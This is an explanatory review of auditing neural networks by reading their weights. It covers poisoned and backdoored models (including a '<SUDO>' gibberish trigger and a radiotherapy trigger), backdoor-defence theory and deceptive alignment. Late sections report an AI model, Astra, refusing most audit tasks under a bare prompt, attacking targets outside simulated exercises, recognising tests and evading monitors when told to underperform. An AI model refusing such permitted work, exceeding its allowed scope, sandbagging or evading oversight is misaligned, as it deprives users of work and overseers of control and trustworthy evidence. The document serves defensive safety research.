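Ahmed's most informative test changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs, moving the vehicles from their standard positions at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 correctly found from the weights that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together. But it named them from its memory of CIFAR-10's standard order, so it read the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. All nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

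Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, including the reordering. Following 125,000 weights through every layer without a calculator may also be too much work for any reader. The errors are good evidence of what Opus 5.5 does when it cannot finish the calculation, but not of what it could do with code.

### Picking out a poisoned language model

Takehi and colleagues proposed that language models could look for hidden problems in other models without running them. Goworek and colleagues tested this on 190-million-parameter language models with the Olmo 3 design. Some were poisoned so that the keyword `<SUDO>` made them write gibberish. The auditing model received a folder containing the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as plain text, and had to identify the poisoned model. It could open files but not run code.

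The team poisoned one model throughout its training and another through extra training at the end. In another test, the auditor compared two LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, one harmless and one malicious. Harmless adapters made the model talk as if to a child or sound depressed. Malicious ones made it lie or run a scam, or contained a backdoor that made it insert malicious links or refuse to help at all.

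| Type of poisoning | Astra correct | Qwen3.8-27B correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that always lies or scams | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning levels | No better than chance |

The counts for Qwen3.8-27B in the first two rows exclude runs that reached the 300-turn limit. Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 answers right about 17 percent of the time, so only Astra's first and third results are better than chance. For the third result, guessing would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1 percent of the time. However, all 32 runs reused the same two harmless and two malicious adapters, so a consistent preference for some irrelevant feature of those files could produce the same score.

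No run found a trigger or correctly described what the poisoning did. In the model poisoned throughout training, Astra noticed that the input weights for a few rare tokens had changed, while in the clean model they still looked random. It mistook these tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the attackers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. An attack whose output was ordinary words might not leave this clue. For the model poisoned at the end of training, Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop writing early.

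The extra training had changed many weights by small amounts. A few lines of code could have isolated those changes by subtracting the clean model's weights, but the auditor could not run code. It probably couldn't read the whole file either. A run of Qwen3.8-27B that reached the turn limit took in about 10 million tokens, which would cover only 5 percent of one model even if every token contained a whole weight. An auditor working this way has to choose which rows to read, and a backdoor could be in the rows it skips.

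The test was also easier than a real audit because the auditor was told that one of the two models was poisoned. It could not answer that both were clean, so the results include no false-alarm rate.

### Clinical networks with planted flaws

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) included healthy networks. The networks screen requests for head and neck radiotherapy using eight numbers, such as dose limits and volumes. A request should go to a physicist if it breaks any of four rules, and otherwise to automated planning. The networks had 433 to 4,801 parameters. Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights and had to find and repair any deviation from the rules without tools.

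The team planted the flaws through the training data. To hide a rule, they included requests that broke it only if those requests also broke another rule, so the network could learn to ignore the hidden one. In other networks, they shifted a threshold for the spinal cord by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose, or planted a trigger that sent requests to automated planning instead of a physicist if the tumour volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The table covers the main set of 433-parameter networks. In black-box testing, the language model could not see the weights but could try up to 150 requests.

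| Planted flaw | Found from the weights | Found by black-box testing | Found by a simple weight statistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden rule | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Shifted threshold | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Opus 5.5 did not get these answers by guessing from the rules. In three attempts without the weights, it chose the same rule each time as the most likely to fail, and it predicted the wrong kind of error. With the weights, it correctly named the ignored rule in the nine networks that had learned to ignore one of the other three rules.

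However, the hidden rules and shifted thresholds were all visible in single neurons. For example, some neurons respond when the requested spinal cord limit is lower than the anatomy allows. A neuron of this kind with weight w and bias b switches on when the shortfall reaches −10b/w gray, which is 2.6 gray if w = 2 and b = −0.52. In the networks with the shifted threshold, the first such neuron switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray, compared with at most 0.03 in the others. Opus 5.5 did this calculation by hand, but a short script can also do it if its writer knows what to look for.

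Clearing a healthy network was harder than finding a flaw, because one faulty neuron can be enough to reveal a flaw, while a clean verdict requires checking everything. Opus 5.5 cleared two of five healthy networks on its own and a third only when the team forced it to answer. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Some of these audits ran out of time or hit a safety filter, so the count may understate what the model can do. Running all 21 networks in the main set on about 400,000 test requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. This worked because the rules were simple enough to write as code.

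### Computation with and without the weights

None of these experiments varied computation and weight access separately. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, did. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict whether simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage would die within a month, and planted a relationship in some of them. In one version, a laboratory value x added

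0.9 × max(x − 6, 0)

to the log-odds of death, so it had no effect up to 6 and added 1.8 at 8. In another version, the risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. Astra had to explain each network and write a simpler formula that reproduced its predictions. It passed if its formula contained the planted effect in the right direction and at no less than half strength.

With the weights in the prompt and no tools, Astra passed 12 of 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, 5 of 6 at 1,217 and 4 of 6 at 3,457. For the largest networks, it wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned. It had worked out how the network behaved near one typical patient and applied the result to all patients.

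Liu and Yang then gave the language model a tool for running calculations. The tool could always compute the network's predictions, but it held the network's weights in only some runs. The table also includes an audit of a 209-weight network trained on records that left out deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4 percent of the patients.

| What Astra had | Planted effects found, 3,457 weights | Planted effects found, 38,401 weights | Neglected group found |
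|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights, no calculator | 4 of 6 | Not tested | 2 of 3 |
| Weights and calculator | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Predictions and calculator | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

Adding the calculator made a clear difference, but removing the weights did not. The formulas were about equally accurate in the last two rows. Across all network sizes, Astra with a calculator found the planted effect in 39 of 39 runs and reported no false effects in 21 runs on networks without one.

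The first row depends on how Liu and Yang worded the instructions. When the system instruction was just "Answer the user's request", Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because the prompt had not said what to compare a group's risk with. When they told it to choose a sensible comparison and continue, it declined none of 24. An audit can therefore fail because the model refuses the task rather than because it lacks the ability.

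A script without a language model also found the neglected group, and took less than a second, but it wrongly put the age boundary at 70. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing what form the bias would take, whereas Astra designed its own search and got the boundary right.

### Reading, computing or guessing

Guessing explains only some of the answers. Shuffling the weights reduced game identification to chance, and without the weights, Opus 5.5 guessed wrongly about the radiotherapy networks. In Ahmed's reordered network, the language model used the weights to group the outputs but guessed their names. An auditor should therefore trust a statement such as "these outputs behave alike" more than the names a model gives them.

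Astra can also do more than match patterns of numbers when a network is small enough. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden neurons of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half of those neurons in a way that left each network's function unchanged. Every weight was different, yet Astra found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths. Astra handled the reordering by working out the function, whereas graph metanetworks have this permutation symmetry built into their design.

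Only Liu and Yang's comparison separates reading from computing, and it favours computing. Nusrat and Nusrat's black-box tests support the same conclusion, since they found the hidden rules and the shifted threshold in two to three minutes, faster than Opus 5.5 found them from the weights. Liu and Yang say those tests did worse than weight reading, but the detection counts do not support that.

Neither study settles this question for backdoors in language models. The clinical networks had at most 20 inputs with known ranges, so a program could find the neglected group, which was large, by trying values across all of them, but no program can try every possible prompt. The radiotherapy triggers are the closest comparison, and neither method found them reliably. Black-box testing found only one, and it counted as a detection only because the team scored the claim on a sample with many requests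 inside the trigger's narrow range. When requests were spread evenly over all the inputs, only 26 percent of those in the range the model named went wrong.

Code that analyzes the weights may be better at finding such triggers. Khilar's scan is a fairly simple calculation, and it worked on language models about twice the size of the ones Goworek and colleagues used. A general-purpose model with Python could run a similar scan or possibly devise one. Goworek and colleagues did not let their auditors use code, and Liu and Yang did not plant a trigger. The missing experiment is to hide a rare trigger in a language model, let every auditor run code, and give only some of them the weights.

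## What a weight audit of a frontier model would need

A frontier developer can solve some security problems without weight reading. For example, ordinary cryptography can show whether someone has altered an approved model.

### Tampering and dispositions

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, often 256 bits long. Changing one weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. A developer who records the hash of an approved checkpoint can compute it again later to check whether the file has changed. At a gigabyte per second, hashing the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model takes less than two and a half minutes. The check needs no model zoo, and it also detects changes made by previously unknown attacks.

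But a hash shows only that two files differ, and rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash just as a backdoor does. To check for rounding, the developer can round the approved copy in the same way and compare hashes again. Further training is harder to repeat exactly, because GPUs working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which produces slightly different rounding errors. Since training is supposed to change the weights, the auditor has to find out what the change does, and weight reading could help with that.

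A weight audit could also help when there is no trusted copy. If a company downloads a fine-tune from a stranger, a matching hash proves that the file arrived intact, but the stranger may have planted a backdoor before uploading it. Poisoned data can also introduce a backdoor during a developer's own training run, and if the developer then approves that checkpoint, later hash checks will still pass.

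A disposition may come from ordinary training, with no tampering to detect. Suppose a model learned to flatter users because the people rating its answers preferred flattery throughout post-training. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint's weights would not separate the flattery from everything else the model learned. To train a clean counterpart, the developer would have to know which ratings caused the problem and remove them. The AuditBench models have clean counterparts because researchers planted each behaviour on purpose, but a model that acquired a disposition in ordinary training may never have had one.

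Intermediate checkpoints can narrow the search. A developer who has saved a copy of the model every thousand steps can measure flattery in each copy and look at the training data from the period when flattery grew fastest. This method requires a behavioural test for flattery, so it can explain a disposition the developer already suspects but is unlikely to find a new one.

### When bad models are rare

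Suppose an auditor has to check 1,000 checkpoints, of which 10 are bad. At one threshold, the oracle that Kabra and colleagues trained caught 94 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean ones. The same rates here would give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | 9.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Clean | 198 | 792 | 990 |

An alarm raises the chance that a checkpoint is bad from 1 percent to only about 4.5 percent. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20 percent to about 0.95 percent.

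Running a second detector on the flagged checkpoints would help if its errors were unrelated to the first's. If it also had the same error rates, both detectors would flag about 9 bad checkpoints and 40 clean ones. But two detectors that use similar weight statistics would probably both flag a clean model with an unusual training recipe. A better follow-up is to look for a different kind of evidence, such as a candidate trigger that the auditor can try on the model.

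A frontier developer usually has one model to judge instead of 1,000, but the arithmetic is the same. If the developer starts with a 1 percent estimate of the chance that the model has a backdoor, an alarm raises it to 4.5 percent. That might justify delaying a release to investigate, because a backdoor in a widely used model could do great damage. But a detector that delays one clean release in five would soon lose the support of the people who have to act on its alarms.

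These rates also come from tiny transformers and one kind of attack. A frontier auditor would have to measure them again on frontier models.

### How many clean models it takes

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that it raises no alarm on n independent clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

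p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean models tested without an alarm | The false-alarm rate could still be |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A detector that raised no false alarms on 20 clean frontier models could therefore still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 14 percent. Even that figure is optimistic, because successive models from one developer often share data and code, and sometimes the same pretraining run. If the 20 models came from only three developers and were only as informative as three independent models, the rate could be as high as 63 percent. The scarcity of large models limits how well detectors can be validated as well as trained.

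The auditor must also know that the 20 models are clean. Otherwise, if the detector flags one of them, the flag could be a false positive or a real problem that everyone else missed.

Detection rates are even harder to measure, because there is no set of frontier models with known backdoors to test on. A developer could plant backdoors in ten copies of its own model. If the detector caught all ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 percent, and the result would apply only to backdoors like the planted ones.

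A narrower claim, about fine-tunes of one frontier model, is easier to test. If a developer made 299 harmless fine-tunes of that model and the detector flagged none of them, the false-alarm rate for similar fine-tunes of that model would probably be below 1 percent. The test might be affordable if the fine-tunes were LoRA adapters. It would not measure the false-alarm rate for other base models, so the developer would have to repeat it for each new base model.

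### What a defender can do in theory

More test models would still leave the problem of an attacker who designs a backdoor to be hard to find. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how far a defender can get against such an attacker. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f, which answers yes or no to each input.
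2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the opposite answer to f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and must decide which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function, which for a neural network would mean all its weights, and can run the function on other random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method.

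This defender has an easier task than someone auditing a model before release, because the defender is given the input to check. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found efficiently even with the full weights. A defender who checks each input as it arrives may still recognise the trigger when someone uses it.

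The game requires the trigger to be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen f. Consider functions that answer yes to exactly one input. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, they could pick the function that answers yes only to x*, then remove that yes by making f* answer yes only to some other random input. The defender would receive f* and an input to which it answers no. A clean function with a random input looks exactly the same, so the defender could only guess.

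#### Relearning the function

When the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. It measures how flexible the class is. If the VC dimension is d, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

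1 − (a constant) × d × ε,

or one half if that is larger. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender does this by relearning the function from examples. The defender draws a random sample of inputs, records the suspect function's answers and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. The sample is small enough that it has at most a one in five chance of including an input where f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with many samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer. Most samples contain no trace of the backdoor, so the vote usually gives the clean function's answer.

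A rarer backdoor is harder to find through trial and error with triggers, but it is easier for this defender, who can use more examples without picking up the backdoor's effects.

The theorem does not provide a practical detector for large models. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so it is roughly 70 billion for a model with 70 billion weights. At that size, the proof guarantees the defender a 95 percent chance of winning only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 21 trillion, and each prediction would require about 4 trillion examples. The best general prediction method also takes exponential time. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real defence might need far less.

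#### Limits on computing power

Christiano and colleagues then require the defender to work in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a class of functions can be learned efficiently from examples, the same voting method gives an efficient defence. The reverse does not hold, because they constructed a class that a defender can protect efficiently but nobody can learn efficiently. That class is artificial, and they know of no natural example.

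No efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator both exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. Cryptographers have shown how to build one from well-studied assumptions.

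So even a defender who has the full description of the function and the trigger can fail to detect a backdoor. Because large neural networks can imitate many circuits, this result is a warning about deliberate attacks, but it does not mean that every backdoor is hard to find. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but that a trained network could easily be obfuscated in the looser sense of being hard to reverse-engineer.

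#### Checking how the function reached its answer

Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If the inputs are random bit strings, each test halves the number of inputs left on a branch, so a branch with 20 tests receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 branches, fewer than one input in 1,000 can end up on branches that long.

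A backdoor that changes very few answers requires a long branch in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to fall on a long branch of the clean tree, so the long branch is almost always in the backdoored one. The defender only has to count the questions on the path to the answer and raise an alarm if there are too many, which takes about as long as running the tree once.

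Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function computes its answer. A useful weight audit would ideally do the same for a language model, but nobody has an equivalent of branch length for one. The obvious candidate, looking for rare events inside the computation, fails on an example from Thomas Read. His logical formula differs from a simple one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in his formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so no gate ever receives an unusual combination. Writing the same formula differently makes the rare event easy to see. Similarly, a detector that looks for odd behaviour in individual neurons might miss a backdoor made of ordinary-looking steps.

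#### From backdoors to deceptive models

The team is mainly interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and behaves uncooperatively otherwise. In the game, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* misbehaves.

Christiano and colleagues point out a flaw in this analogy. In the game, the attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defences depend on that restriction. Deceptive alignment comes from the model's architecture and training data, without a randomly chosen trigger. A defence that relearns the function from examples is therefore unsatisfying, because a similar learning process may have produced the deception and could produce it again.

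A mechanistic defence might work better if it could find the part of the model that recognises training. The defender here also has a record of how the model was trained, an advantage the game doesn't include. In the team's circuit construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build f* could easily detect the trigger. Training data and intermediate checkpoints might help in a similar way with a real model, though this is an analogy and hasn't been proved. If so, auditors who can see the training process would have an advantage.

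### Who has access to the weights

Developers hold the weights, the intermediate checkpoints and the training data of their own models. Outside auditors usually have none of these and can only send prompts to the finished model. The access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit:

| Purpose | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Check whether an approved file has changed | The current file and the approved hash |
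| Describe what further training changed | Both sets of weights, plus thousands of labelled fine-tunes of the same base if the tool is a trained reader |
| Trace how a disposition arose | Intermediate checkpoints and training records |
| Look for a backdoor without a reference copy | The weights, plus comparable models to show what is normal |

Developers have a security reason to limit this access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened its controls on who can use them. Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, so a stolen copy would be dangerous.

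Outsiders tested Astra's alignment by examining its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days in total, including two with high-throughput access to a checkpoint whose chain of thought, or written reasoning, it could read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Neither organisation inspected the weights in these tests, and three days would be very little time to build a weight reader for a new base model.

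An auditor could inspect a model's weights without taking a copy if the developer ran the auditor's program on its own computers and released only the result. The developer would need to check that the program doesn't leak weights through its output, and the auditor would need to know that the program had read the right file. If the developer had published the file's hash beforehand, the program could confirm that the file matched. A separate check would have to show that customers are using the model in that file. If the audit used a trained reader, the auditor would also need permission to make fine-tuned copies of the model, and enough of the developer's computing power to do so.

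### What developers report doing

OpenAI assessed Astra mainly through its behaviour and its chain of thought. In one test, the company gave Astra the earlier part of conversations from 54,218 tasks that employees had given to coding agents, and had it produce the next turn. Another language model simulated the results of Astra's tool calls, and a monitor looked for misconduct. The monitor found 34 cases at the second-highest severity level, compared with 73 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and none at the highest level.

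Astra's chain of thought mentioned that it was being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks, against 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had an advantage when the tasks where either model mentioned this were left out, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

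AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulated tasks whose instructions didn't mention internet access. This fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, these results are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones.

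The chain of thought is also becoming less reliable as evidence. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, the model could evade monitors built to catch this. Astra can also solve more problems than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs "alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought". OpenAI is investigating methods that monitor activations, but neither the overview nor the system card's alignment section mentions reading weights.

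Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several methods for studying model internals. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Attribution graphs trace which internal features contributed to an output. Anthropic also used features from sparse autoencoders and "white-box model diffing", which compares the internals of two models. Diffing can use either activations or weights. The other methods use activations, so their results depend on the inputs the auditors choose.

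Weight reading may have an advantage here, because a model that isn't running cannot recognise a test. Introspection adapters lack this advantage because they run the suspect model, which could still respond differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

Weight reading could share a weakness of current audits. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the evaluators in that model's audit came from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A reader built from a copy of the model it inspects could have the same problem. If the base model tends to classify flattery as good manners, a reader made from it might describe a flattering fine-tune as polite. An auditor could check for this by comparing the reader's descriptions with those of a reader built from an unrelated model, but the weight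 readers that have worked best so far rely on sharing a base model with the fine-tunes they describe.
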